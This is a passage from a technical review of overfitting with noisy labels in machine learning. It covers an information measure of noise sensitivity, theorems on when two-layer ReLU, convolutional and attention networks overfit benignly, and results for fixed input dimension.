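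The expressed information V(x) measures how much of the noise affects the prediction at a new input x. It is the entropy of that prediction across many training runs, each on a fresh sample. V(x) is zero if every run gives the same answer and one bit if the runs split evenly between two answers.

For two classes, V determines the excess risk wherever the most common prediction is the right one. Let π(x) be the probability that a training run gives the less common answer at x, and let η(x) be the probability that the label at x is 1. If the most common prediction is right everywhere, then

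excess risk = E[|2η(x) − 1| π(x)],

and V(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability π(x). For one-nearest-neighbour with 20% flips, π tends to 0.2 and |2η − 1| is 0.6, so the excess risk tends to 0.12, in agreement with the earlier formula for its total error, 2q(1 − q).

Nikolaou tested this on an artificial task where each input has one informative feature with eight possible values and 16 irrelevant bits. On average, 15% of the labels are wrong. The table shows results for 4,096 training examples. All six methods fit the training labels, except for a few unavoidable errors where identical inputs have conflicting labels.

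| Method | V (bits) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise and smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Network with 512 hidden units | 0.47 | 0.075 |
| One-nearest-neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

Nikolaou built the "memorise and smooth" method to show that memorising wrong labels can be harmless. The method returns the stored label for any training input, and for other inputs it takes a majority vote among training examples with the same informative feature. New inputs almost never match training inputs exactly, so the memorised errors rarely affect predictions.

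As the training set grew from 256 to 4,096 examples, the network's excess risk rose from 0.051 to 0.075 and V rose from 0.35 to 0.47 bits. Under Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture, the network would reproduce the label noise at test time, giving an excess risk of 0.10. Catastrophic overfitting would give 0.35 on this task. The network may be moving towards 0.10 rather than starting to overfit catastrophically, but the experiment is too small to show where the rise would stop.

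Across 120 combinations of method, noise level and sample size, V and excess risk had a rank correlation of 0.96. Such a high correlation is unsurprising, because with two classes V is nearly a rescaled version of the error that noise causes. V measures how much label noise affects a network's predictions, but doesn't explain why it affects some networks more than others.

V is more useful as a measurement, because computing it doesn't require correct labels. On five small real datasets with different amounts of added noise, Nikolaou picked the interpolating method with the lowest V, and that method also had the lowest test error in 16 of 17 cases.

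Nikolaou uses the information measure to divide the regimes slightly differently from Mallinar and colleagues. Overfitting is benign if V and the share of inputs with a wrong majority prediction both vanish, tempered if only V stays positive, and catastrophic if the majority prediction stays wrong on some share of inputs. The two definitions disagree if V tends to one bit in a two-class task while the majority prediction is correct. The classifier then ends up guessing, which Mallinar and colleagues would call catastrophic but which is tempered under Nikolaou's definition.

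A simpler test is to train two copies of a network on separate data and see how often they disagree. Nakkiran and Bansal found that the two networks disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with the test labels. Nikolaou shows that these rates cannot match for a benign method when labels are noisy, because its copies eventually agree almost everywhere while their error on noisy labels stays at the Bayes risk. In the artificial task, two nearest-neighbour classifiers disagreed on 29.5% of inputs and had an error of 27.3%, while two random forests disagreed on 1.4% and had an error of 15.4%.

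### Has any network been clearly benign or catastrophic?

None of the networks in these experiments is clearly benign or catastrophic as n grows, though several results come closer to benign. Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether some task would produce either regime.

For image classifiers, the best candidate for the benign regime is a group of networks that vote. Nakkiran and Bansal report that ensembles of interpolating networks come much closer to the best possible classifier than their members do, especially with noisy labels. If each network's mistakes are like random draws from the label noise, different networks will make them on different images. If each network is wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a vote of five would be wrong 16% of the time, and a vote of 25 less than 2%. Networks trained on the same data from different starting weights are not fully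 independent, but in some of Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, combining them helped about as much as combining networks trained on different data. The ensemble still interpolates, because every member fits the training labels.

Some papers use "benign" in a weaker sense, judging a network by a single training run. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 overfits CIFAR-10 benignly, while the test loss of a ResNet50 on ImageNet rises as it fits the training set more closely. The paper also proves that label noise can rule out benign overfitting when the number of parameters grows only in proportion to n. Linear regression behaves similarly when the ratio d/n is fixed.

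In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, for up to a million epochs. The largest network's test loss rose while the network learned the wrong labels, then began to fall again after about 7,000 epochs. Kubo and colleagues describe the final state as benign overfitting. But they did not vary the number of training images, and the two smaller networks fitted the labels just as well without their test loss falling a second time.

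Their measurements suggest how a network might limit the harm from noisy labels. In the later layers of the two larger networks, the average response to mislabelled images of a class moved away from the average response to correctly labelled ones. Correctly classified test images produced responses close to those of the correctly labelled group.

The strongest evidence for nearly benign overfitting comes from small language models. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. They scored the first digit of each answer. The transformer learned nearly all the wrong answers but was still almost perfect on new additions. Results were similar with 2% and 10% wrong answers, and on a task that required combining two facts about fictional people.

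With a noise profile of slope one, the transformer would have made errors on about 5% of new additions. The result also conflicts with Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture, since the transformer can clearly learn the correct first digit. However, they state the conjecture only for "natural" distributions, a term they don't define, and it may not cover synthetic arithmetic. Du and colleagues did not test how the error changes with n, so their result does not establish a regime either.

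They also looked for the correct answer inside the transformer while it processed mislabelled additions. Decoding its second layer gave the correct first digit about half of the time and the memorised wrong one about 10% of the time. By the final layer, the wrong digit had almost completely replaced the correct one. The transformer seems to compute the sum first and then override it for the examples it has memorised, which leaves new sums largely unaffected.

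Du and colleagues expect this to break down with more noise. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, two-layer networks learned addition modulo 113 from half of the 12,769 possible sums, with 80% of the labels wrong. Memorised noise badly corrupted the networks' answers to new sums, but the hidden units' weights still followed wave patterns that encode the correct rule. Keeping only the strongest frequency in each unit brought test accuracy close to 100%. The discarded frequencies held most of the memorised noise, so the resulting network no longer interpolates.

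## Can a trained ReLU network overfit benignly when the input dimension is high?

Trained ReLU networks can overfit benignly in high dimensions, at least when they have two layers and the data is simple and artificial. Several theorems show that such networks can fit every wrong label while their test error approaches the Bayes risk. Most of these theorems require the input dimension d to be at least of order n², where n is the number of training examples, so they do not conflict with the tempered image classifiers in the experiments. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, which by that rule would allow about 55 training images, while the actual training set has 50,000.

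### How a classifier can absorb a wrong label

Most of the theorems use some version of a two-cluster model. Each example has a clean label ỹ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x = ỹμ + z. The vector μ is the signal, and z is standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions, so one class is centered at μ and the other at −μ. With probability q, the observed label y is the opposite of ỹ.

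In high dimension, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal. Each has a squared length of about d, while the inner product of two of them is typically about √d, with a random sign. For d = 100,000, √d is about 316.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, explain the consequences with a very simple classifier, the sum of the training inputs multiplied by their labels. Each clean example adds μ to this sum and each mislabelled one subtracts it. With k mislabelled examples,

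w = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ = (n − 2k)μ + Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ.

The first term alone would classify as well as any method can. The second term contains only noise, but it lets w fit the wrong labels. At a mislabelled training example j, the score in favour of the wrong label is

yⱼ w·xⱼ ≈ d − (n − 2k)‖μ‖² ± √(nd).

The d is the inner product of zⱼ with its own copy in the sum. A new input has no copy there, so its score in favour of the right label is

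ỹ w·x ≈ (n − 2k)‖μ‖² ± √(nd).

The classifier therefore fits the wrong labels and still classifies new inputs correctly if (n − 2k)‖μ‖² is well above √(nd) but below d. When few labels are wrong, ‖μ‖² must lie between about √(d/n) and d/n. This range is wide only if d is much larger than n.

The table shows the scores for n = 100, k = 10 and d = 100,000. The standard deviations include some smaller terms that the formulas leave out.

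| ‖μ‖² | Score for the wrong label, mislabelled training example | Score for the right label, new input | Error on clean test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99,200 ± 3,200 | 800 ± 3,200 | 40% |
| 400 | 68,000 ± 3,600 | 32,000 ± 3,500 | Almost 0 |
| 2,000 | −60,000 ± 4,800 | 160,000 ± 4,800 | Almost 0 |

With the weakest signal, overfitting is very harmful, because the sum is wrong on 40% of new inputs while the sign of μ·x would be wrong on only 0.08%. At ‖μ‖² = 400, overfitting is harmless. At ‖μ‖² = 2,000, the sum is a good classifier but no longer fits the wrong labels.

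### Why training finds something close to this sum

Gradient descent usually minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), rather than computing this sum directly. The loss shrinks as the score y f(x) grows but never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, its weights can therefore grow without limit, and only their direction matters.

For a linear classifier, this is the direction of the maximum-margin solution, the smallest-norm w that satisfies yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training input. Under these constraints it equals 1/‖w‖, so the smallest norm gives the largest margin. This solution is the classification counterpart of the minimum-norm interpolator.

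The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) optimality conditions for such a problem require w = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢ, where each weight λᵢ is nonnegative and is zero if the example's score exceeds 1. If the inputs are exactly orthogonal and have the same squared length L, the score of example j is λⱼL. Every λⱼ is then 1/L, and the maximum-margin classifier is the simple sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ divided by L.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved that the weights are nearly equal when the inputs are nearly orthogonal. If all inputs have the same length, and their squared length is at least κn times the largest inner product between any two of them, with κ ≥ 3, then the largest weight is at most κ/(κ − 2) times the smallest. For κ = 10, this ratio is at most 1.25.

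If gradient flow brings the training loss of a two-layer network low enough, the weights W are known to converge in direction to a point that satisfies the KKT conditions for minimising ‖W‖ subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1. Such a point need not have the largest possible margin, but Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved that if the inputs are nearly orthogonal, every such point classifies new inputs like a linear classifier whose weight vector is a weighted sum of the training examples.

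The theorem covers leaky ReLU units, which output z for positive z and az for negative z, with a between 0 and 1. The largest weight in the sum is at most about 1/a² times the smallest. The theorem holds for networks of any width with any starting weights.

This ratio limits the label noise the proof can handle. If a mislabelled example can have τ times the weight of a clean one, the wrong labels might outweigh the right ones once qτ exceeds 1 − q. The guarantee for leaky ReLU networks covers noise rates up to 0.49a², which is about 12% for a = 0.5 but only 0.5% for a = 0.1.

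The orthogonality condition is stronger than it needs to be. In the example with ‖μ‖² = 400, even κ = 3 would require inner products below about 335, and the signal alone contributes 400. But the KKT conditions are easy to solve directly if the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal. Write M for w·μ. A clean example needs M + λd = 1 and a mislabelled one needs −M + λd = 1, which gives weights of (1 − M)/d and (1 + M)/d. Substituting these into the sum gives

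M = (n − 2k)‖μ‖² / (d + n‖μ‖²).

Here M is 0.23, so each mislabelled example has about 1.6 times the weight of a clean one, and the classifier still classifies almost every new input correctly. At ‖μ‖² = 2,000, the ratio is about 3.3. The extra weight lets the maximum-margin classifier fit wrong labels that the simple sum misses.

### What the theorems require

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, gave one of the first guarantees for networks outside the lazy regime. They used a smoothed leaky ReLU, the logistic loss and ordinary gradient descent, and trained only the first layer. The theorem needs d to be at least of order n² log n and of order n‖μ‖², and ‖μ‖² to be at least of order log n. The noise rate must be below some small constant, though an adversary may choose which labels to flip. The training loss then goes to zero, and the test error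 is at most

q + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd))

for a constant C. With random label flips, no method can do better except for the constants in the exponent. The width can be anything, and the weights move far from their starting values, by a large multiple of their initial norm in the first step if the signal is strong.

The main difficulty in the proof is that gradient descent gives the most weight to badly fitted examples, so mislabelled examples, which oppose the signal, could come to dominate training. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett proved that this doesn't happen by showing that the factors by which the loss scales each example's gradient stay within a constant ratio of one another. They do so because the examples are nearly orthogonal, which means that a step on one example mainly improves the fit to that example. An example that is fitted worse than the others therefore gets larger steps until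 it catches up.

That argument fails for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is exactly zero for any example with a score of at least 1. George, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, instead counted how often clean and mislabelled examples update each hidden unit. They used ordinary ReLU units and inputs of length 1. Translated to the scale of the two-cluster model, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they found three outcomes:

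- If ‖μ‖² is below √(d/n), the network fits every label but misclassifies a new input with probability at least 1/8.
- If ‖μ‖² is between √d and d/n, the network fits every label and its error on clean test labels is at most about exp(−‖μ‖⁴/d).
- If ‖μ‖² is between d/n and d/k, the network fits the clean examples, never fits the mislabelled ones, and still predicts well.

The last outcome is possible only because a ReLU unit passes on no gradient when its input is negative. When the signal is strong, the clean examples shift the weights so far that a mislabelled example no longer activates any unit, and its loss stays at 1 for the rest of training. This cannot happen with leaky ReLU, whose units always pass on some gradient.

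George and colleagues compared their results with the earlier theorems for the logistic loss and concluded that benign overfitting occurs for signals between roughly √(d/n) and d/n on this scale. The calculation with the simple sum gives the same limits.

The requirement that d be of order n² comes from a worst-case bound, which treats the inner products between one example's noise and that of the others as if they all had the same sign. Each is about √d in size, so they would add up to about n√d, which is less than d only when d exceeds n². But their signs are random, so the sum is usually about √(nd) in size, which is less than d once d exceeds n.

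Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024) took advantage of this in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*. They used the singular values of the whole noise matrix instead of bounding each inner product. These singular values stay between two constants once d is a large enough multiple of n. For leaky ReLU networks with the hinge loss, they proved that the error on clean test labels is at most exp(−Ca²d/k) if the signal is strong enough and k is a small enough fraction of n.

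A linear classifier illustrates why d/k matters. Suppose its signal part contributes A to the score of every clean example and −A to the score of every mislabelled one. To fit the mislabelled examples, the noise part u must contribute more than A to each of their scores. If the k noise vectors are orthogonal with squared length d, this requires ‖u‖² to be at least kA²/d. At a new input, u·z then has a standard deviation of at least A√(k/d). The signal is therefore at most √(d/k) standard deviations above zero, however strong it is, so some errors remain. Karhadkar and colleagues also proved a similar lower bound for the trained network, with a different constant.

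The table compares the conditions for benign overfitting, again without constants or logarithms. The second row assumes a fixed number of clusters with nearly orthogonal centres.

| Network and loss | Input dimension | Signal | Width | Bound on added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth leaky ReLU, logistic | d ≥ n² and d ≥ n‖μ‖² | ‖μ‖² ≥ 1 | Any | exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/d) |
| Leaky ReLU, logistic | d ≥ n² and d ≥ n‖μ‖² | ‖μ‖² ≥ 1 | Any | exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/d) |
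| ReLU, hinge | d ≥ n² | √d ≤ ‖μ‖² ≤ d/n | m ≥ log n | exp(−‖μ‖⁴/d) |
| Leaky ReLU, hinge | d ≥ n | ‖μ‖² ≥ d/k | Any | exp(−d/k) |

These exponentially small errors depend on the gap between the clusters, which leaves almost no inputs near the decision boundary. Frei, Vardi and colleagues also studied Gaussian inputs without such a gap. The sign of one high-variance coordinate determines the clean label, and the other coordinates all have variance 1. For their result, they require the square root of the effective rank R₀ to exceed n, up to a logarithm. If the high-variance coordinate has variance d^(3/4), d must be at least of order n⁴, and the added error shrinks only as d^(−1/4). With 100 examples and 100 million dimensions, the added error is about 1%, before constants and logarithms.

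CIFAR-10 does not meet even the weakest requirement, that d be of order n, because its d is about 6% of n. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett left open whether networks can overfit benignly when they have more parameters than examples but n exceeds d. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) studies data of fixed dimension, where n exceeds d once the sample is large enough.

### Signal and noise in separate patches

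Another group of theorems uses a rough model of an image in which only some regions reveal the class. Each input has two patches of d numbers. One patch is ỹμ, and the other is Gaussian noise with variance ν² per coordinate. A two-layer convolutional network applies the same filters to both patches and adds the results.

In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a sharp boundary for this model with ReLU units and randomly flipped labels. If n‖μ‖⁴ is at least a constant times ν⁴d, the trained network's test error is at most q + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cν⁴d)). If n‖μ‖⁴ is below a smaller constant times ν⁴d, the test error is at least q + 0.1. The training loss becomes arbitrarily small in both cases. With ν = 1, the boundary is again at ‖μ‖² = √(d/n), up to constants.

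For an example on each side, take n = 1,000, d = 100 million, ν = 1 and q = 0.1. The noise patch then has a length of about 10,000.

- **Benign side.** A signal of length 50 gives n‖μ‖⁴ = 6.25 billion, about 62 times ν⁴d. In the simple sum of training inputs, the signal contributes 800 × 2,500 = 2,000,000 to the score of a new input, against random variation of about √(nd) = 316,000. The sum almost never misclassifies a clean test example.
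- **Harmful side.** A signal of length 8 gives n‖μ‖⁴ = 4.1 million, about 4% of ν⁴d. The signal contributes only 51,200 to the score, against the same random variation, so the sum misclassifies about 44% of clean test examples.

The boundary for the weaker signal would be at about 24,000 training examples. The theorem does not apply with more data than that, because n² would exceed d, so it cannot confirm that overfitting becomes benign there.

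Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, had earlier studied the same kind of data without label flips. Their units raise the ReLU output to a power b above 2, which changes the conditions under which overfitting is benign. Their network learns mainly the signal if n(‖μ‖/(ν√d))^b is large, and mainly the noise if it is small.

This condition follows from requiring the network to learn the signal before it memorises the noise. With a power b, a unit's gradient on a patch grows with its existing response to that patch, and the initial response is proportional to the patch's length. The time to learn the signal is therefore proportional to 1/‖μ‖^b. The time to memorise one noise patch is proportional to n/(ν√d)^b, where the factor n arises because only one of the n examples contains that patch.

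In the example with n = 1,000 and d = 100 million, the boundary is at a signal length of about 18 for ReLU units, 316 for squared ReLU units and 1,000 for cubed ones. The figure for squared units comes from a condition in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025), and the theorem for cubed units needs a much larger d than the example has. The signal of length 50 is therefore on the benign side for ReLU units and the harmful side for squared ones, so the activation function helps determine the regime, as it does in lazy networks.

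The training algorithm also matters. Huang and colleagues proved that a network of squared ReLU units trained by standard gradient descent has a test error of at least 0.24 when the signal is weak. If the algorithm flips a new random small share of the labels at every step, the same network learns the signal and its test error goes to zero when d is much larger than n². The flipping keeps the network from memorising the noise patches, but it also keeps the training loss from going to zero. Because the network predicts well without fitting the training data closely, this isn't benign overfitting.

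The results from Cao's and Huang's groups are weaker evidence about noisy labels because their data contain none. Cao and colleagues proved that, on the benign side of their boundary, the network fits the training labels through the signal and hardly memorises the noise patches. Only Kou and colleagues proved that a convolutional network can fit wrong labels harmlessly.

### Are these networks just linear classifiers?

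In most of the theorems so far, the networks arguably do nothing a linear classifier could not do. A hyperplane separates the two clusters, and Frei, Vardi and colleagues prove that their networks end up with linear decision boundaries. The theorem of Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett even covers a network with one hidden unit, whose output has the same sign as a linear function of x because the activation function is strictly increasing and passes through zero.

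The weights in these networks move far from initialization, so the results go beyond lazy training. But a network whose weights have moved far could still have learned only a linear rule. That objection would be decisive if benign overfitting disappeared as soon as the task required a nonlinear rule.

*Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (2023) tests this with four clusters. The clusters centred on μ₁ and −μ₁ have the label +1, and those centred on μ₂ and −μ₂ have the label −1. A linear classifier through the origin gives μ₁ and −μ₁ opposite labels, so it gets one of them wrong, and likewise for μ₂ and −μ₂. It therefore does no better than guessing when the clusters are equally common.

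The simple sum of training examples fails for the same reason. The contributions of μ₁ and −μ₁ cancel, as do those of μ₂ and −μ₂, leaving little except Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ. In high dimension this remainder fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but does not help predict the labels of new inputs, so a network that behaved like the sum would overfit catastrophically.

A ReLU network can do better because each unit learns only from the examples that activate it. If a unit responds more to the cluster at μ₁ than to the one at −μ₁, the two clusters' contributions to its gradient no longer cancel, and its weight vector can turn towards μ₁. Four units are enough to compute the correct rule, which compares |μ₁·x| with |μ₂·x|, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t).

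The XOR paper proved that a ReLU network trained by gradient descent on data with some flipped labels first overfits catastrophically, then benignly later in training. A network that has fit the noise can therefore still come to generalize well, and benign overfitting does not require a linear decision boundary.

This answers the objection in principle, but it requires a very high input dimension. Karhadkar and colleagues report that the XOR theorem assumes d is at least of order n⁵, which is roughly ten billion input dimensions for 100 training examples. The theorem also covers only one nonlinear rule, with well-separated clusters.

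### Why classification is easier than regression

A classifier only has to get the sign of its score right, whereas a regression model has to get the value right. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) compares the two tasks for linear models. With enough dimensions, the maximum-margin classifier is the same function as the minimum-norm fit to labels of +1 and −1, but that function can perform very differently when measured by classification error than by regression error.

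The two-cluster example with ‖μ‖² = 400 shows how large the difference can be. The KKT conditions give every training example a score of exactly 1 for its label, so the maximum-margin classifier is also the minimum-norm interpolator. With 10% of labels flipped, the best prediction of a label's value is about ±0.8, but the fit predicts about ±0.23 at new inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

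This fit is a poor regression model. Its excess risk is about (0.8 − 0.23)² = 0.33, about half the 0.64 from always predicting zero. It is still a nearly perfect classifier, because its predictions are on the correct side of zero by about eight standard deviations.

The formula for M implies that, in general, the fit multiplies the signal by n‖μ‖²/(d + n‖μ‖²). Regression needs this factor to be close to 1, which requires ‖μ‖² to be much larger than d/n. Classification works even when the factor is small, as long as the remaining signal exceeds the noise, and this only requires ‖μ‖² to be much larger than √(d/n). When d is much larger than n, regression therefore fails but classification still works over a wide range of signal strengths.

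This also explains how classifiers can do well when d is only a constant multiple of n, although linear regression is never benign at a fixed ratio of d to n. In regression, fitting the noise adds at least σ²n/d to the error. In the theorem of Karhadkar and colleagues, the added classification error is at most exp(−Ca²d/k). Doubling d halves the regression bound but squares the classification bound, for instance from 1% to 0.01%.

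There is no contradiction even under the strict definitions of the three regimes. If d/n and the share of flipped labels stay fixed, so does the ratio of d to the number of flipped labels, k, and the lower bound on the classification error stays above zero. Karhadkar and colleagues call this benign because a large enough d/k makes the error as small as desired. Under the definition of Mallinar and colleagues, it is tempered, with a very small excess risk. The error goes to zero only if d grows faster than k.

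### Attention models

The same competition between signal and noise appears in attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much weight to give each token of its input. In *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) studied a single attention head on inputs that contain signal tokens and noise tokens. They proved that, under suitable conditions, after two steps of gradient descent the model fits noisy labels and still predicts nearly optimally. They also proved that a large enough ratio of signal token length to noise token length is both necessary and sufficient for benign overfitting.

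*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) studies a different kind of memorisation. In in-context learning, a transformer reads labelled examples in its input and then classifies a new query without changing its weights. Overfitting here means reproducing the wrong labels in those examples.

In one experiment, the model memorised these context labels even though 40% of them were wrong, and it still classified every clean query correctly. Higher input dimensions delayed this behaviour but did not prevent it, whereas in the two-cluster calculation a higher dimension makes wrong labels easier to fit. As expected, a weaker signal hurt performance. In one configuration where the classes were too close together, the model underfitted rather than overfitting harmfully, since it neither memorised the wrong labels nor classified new queries well.

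## What happens when the input dimension is fixed and the data grow?

For standard ReLU networks that fit noisy labels in a fixed input dimension, theorists have so far proved only tempered or catastrophic overfitting. The main obstacle to benign overfitting is that each wrong label distorts the predictions around it, and adding data does not reduce the total share of the input space affected. Benign overfitting is possible, but it requires a fitted function with extremely narrow spikes, which ordinary kernels and ReLU networks do not produce.

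### Why more data does not dilute the damage

Suppose that n training inputs are spread evenly over a unit cube in d dimensions. The volume per input is about 1/n, so neighbouring inputs are roughly n^(−1/d) apart. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label is also wrong at nearby points. If it is wrong out to a fixed fraction of the spacing, the error covers a ball whose volume is a constant divided by n. If a fraction q of the labels are wrong, there are qn such balls, and their total volume is a constant times q, regardless of n.

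For example, suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and each spoils the predictions within a ball whose radius is a quarter of n^(−1/d). The balls cover 5% of the space in one dimension and 2% in two, whether there are a thousand examples or a billion. In ten dimensions they cover only about 0.00002%, but if the radius is n^(−1/d) itself, their total volume is about 26% of the space. A high dimension can therefore make the damage tiny or leave it large, depending on how quickly the fit recovers away from a wrong label, but more data doesn't remove the damage in either case.

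The only way out is for the spikes to become narrow compared with the spacing of the data.

### A theorem for smooth fits

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* turns the geometric argument into a theorem. A Sobolev norm of order k and exponent s measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to order k by integrating their absolute values raised to the power s. Narrow spikes have large derivatives, so a function with a small norm cannot have many such spikes.

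The theorem requires the order k to lie between d/s and 1.5d/s. Below this range, arbitrarily narrow spikes can add almost nothing to a function's norm, so the norm does not control the function's values at individual points. For d = 10 and s = 2, k can be 6 or 7.

Take any exact fit whose norm is at most A times the smallest possible. For large enough n, its excess error is, with high probability, at least

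C · A^(−sd/(ks − d)),

where C does not depend on n. For d = 3, k = 2 and s = 2, the exponent is −6, so allowing twice the minimum norm weakens the guarantee by a factor of 64. The result holds for absolute error, squared error and most other regression losses, as long as the true function is itself smooth.

The proof has three steps:

1. **Find a cheap exact fit.** Place a separate bump at each training input, as high as its label and narrow enough not to overlap its neighbours. The s-th power of this function's norm is of order n^(ks/d), so the minimum-norm fit cannot cost more.
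2. **Find many isolated noisy labels.** With high probability, a constant share of the training inputs have very noisy labels and are at least a constant times n^(−1/d) from their nearest neighbour.
3. **Show that the fit cannot recover quickly at most of them.** Returning to the truth within a distance c·n^(−1/d) of one noisy label costs at least about n^(ks/d − 1)/c^(ks − d). If c is small, doing this at most of the noisy labels would exceed the total from the first step. The fit therefore stays wrong in order n balls, each with a volume of order 1/n.

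The upper limit on k appears to come from the first step. Fitting two training inputs that are very close together requires very steep bumps, and the penalty for such a bump has finite variance only if ks is below 1.5d.

*Mind the spikes* proves a similar result for fits that do not interpolate the data exactly. For s = 2 and the same range of k, it covers any fit whose training error is below the noise variance by a fixed fraction and whose norm is comparable to that of the exact fit. Stopping training slightly before the network fits every label would therefore not make overfitting benign.

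### Trained classifiers on a line and on a sphere

Neither theorem shows what a trained network does, because training need not keep any of these norms small. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, analysed trained two-layer ReLU networks. They used the same task as Mallinar and colleagues' sphere experiment, in which the correct label is always +1, but with different input dimensions. They assume that gradient flow has brought the network to a KKT point of the margin problem.

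In one dimension, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, they proved that for large n the error on clean test labels lies between cq⁵ and C√q, where c and C are constants. The overfitting is therefore tempered at any width that allows an exact fit. But the range is wide: at q = 10%, it runs from 0.001% to 32% before multiplying by c and C.

The lower bound comes from runs of wrong labels. A single −1 label forces the network's score below zero at that input, but the score could be negative on only a very narrow interval. If five neighbouring inputs all have the label −1, the score of a KKT network must be negative along at least one whole gap between them. There are about q⁵n such runs and a typical gap has length 1/n, so the total length of these gaps again does not depend on n.

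The upper bound comes from a capacity argument. Along the line, the labels change sign at most about 2qn times, so a network with on the order of qn units can fit them. The capacity of the KKT networks is also on the order of qn, however wide they are, so a standard learning bound limits their error to about √(qn/n) = √q. This bound is informative when few labels are wrong, although capacity bounds are usually useless for networks that fit noise.

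The two bounds match under the stronger assumption that training reaches a local minimum of the weight norm among networks that satisfy the margin constraints. The error is then proportional to q. Where a wrong label of −1 has a +1 on each side, the score rises linearly from exactly −1 at that input to exactly 1 at the next, so the network misclassifies half of the gap between them. Between two neighbouring +1 labels, the score stays positive. The result is similar to connecting neighbouring data points with straight lines, which has an error of q in one dimension.

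On a high-dimensional sphere, the same kind of network overfits benignly. The theorem requires d to be at least of order n², up to logarithmic factors, and q to be below some constant. It also requires the squared weight norm to be within a factor of order 1/√q of the smallest possible. Under these conditions, the error falls exponentially as d grows.

This happens because the network can fit the labels with a much smaller norm if it uses its biases, the constants that hidden units add to their inputs. With these, it can output a positive constant everywhere and then needs extra weights only to fit the qn wrong labels, for a squared norm of order qn. If the biases are small, the network must also fit each correct label separately, because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, and the squared norm is of order n. For small q, a network with a near-minimal norm must therefore rely on its biases.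 A new input is nearly orthogonal to all the weight vectors, so its score is close to the positive constant.

Kornowski and colleagues also prove a theorem for every KKT point, without assuming a near-minimal norm, but its conditions are much stricter. The output weights must stay fixed, q must be at most of order 1/m², and d must be at least of order n⁴m⁴. For 100 examples and ten hidden units, that is about a trillion dimensions.

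Without biases, overfitting can be catastrophic even when every input has the same correct label. A network with two hidden units and no biases has an error of at least 50% if it fits even one wrong label. With m units, the error is at least 2^(−m), or about 0.1% for ten units, but it can be much higher. When the training inputs are exactly orthogonal and many labels are wrong, even very wide networks without biases have KKT points with an error close to 50%.

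Only experiments cover intermediate dimensions. Kornowski and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 500 and on 2,000 examples. When d was small compared with n, the error was roughly equal to the flip rate q. As d increased, the error fell towards zero for low q, but for q near 50% it stayed well above zero even in the highest dimension they tried. Networks with 50 and 3,000 units had almost identical error curves, and adding a third layer made little difference.

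Overfitting became nearly benign without d reaching n². With 500 examples, n² is 250,000, but the comparison of widths used dimensions of only 250, 2,000 and 10,000. Kornowski and colleagues leave open what happens in any fixed dimension above one. As the data grow, n eventually far exceeds any fixed d, so their experiments suggest that overfitting ends up tempered, as in the ten-dimensional experiment of Mallinar and colleagues. However, results at two sample sizes are weak evidence of what happens as n grows without bound.

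### When the loss function decides the regime

Tall spikes do more harm in regression than in classification, where only the sign of the score matters. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) analysed two-layer ReLU networks of unlimited width with one-dimensional inputs. It studied the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, where the network can also add a straight line without penalty.

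Test error here is the average of |error|^s. When 1 ≤ s < 2, which includes absolute error (s = 1), the network's overfitting is tempered, and its test error is at most a constant times 1/(2 − s) times that of the true function. When s ≥ 2, which includes squared error (s = 2), the same network's overfitting is catastrophic, and its test error grows without bound as n increases.

The cause is a small difference between this network and linear interpolation. Suppose four neighbouring inputs have labels 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the labels farther out bend the curve the other way. Linear interpolation gives a flat top between the two middle inputs. The smallest-norm network instead continues the rising line past the second input until it meets the falling line, extended back from the third. Both curves have the same total change in slope, but the penalty on the biases gives one sharp bend a smaller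 norm than two gentler ones.

If the outer gaps have length ℓ and the middle gap has length g, the two lines have slopes of 1/ℓ and −1/ℓ and meet at a height of 1 + g/(2ℓ). The peak height is 1.5 when the gaps are equal and 51 when the outer gaps are a hundredth as long as the middle one.

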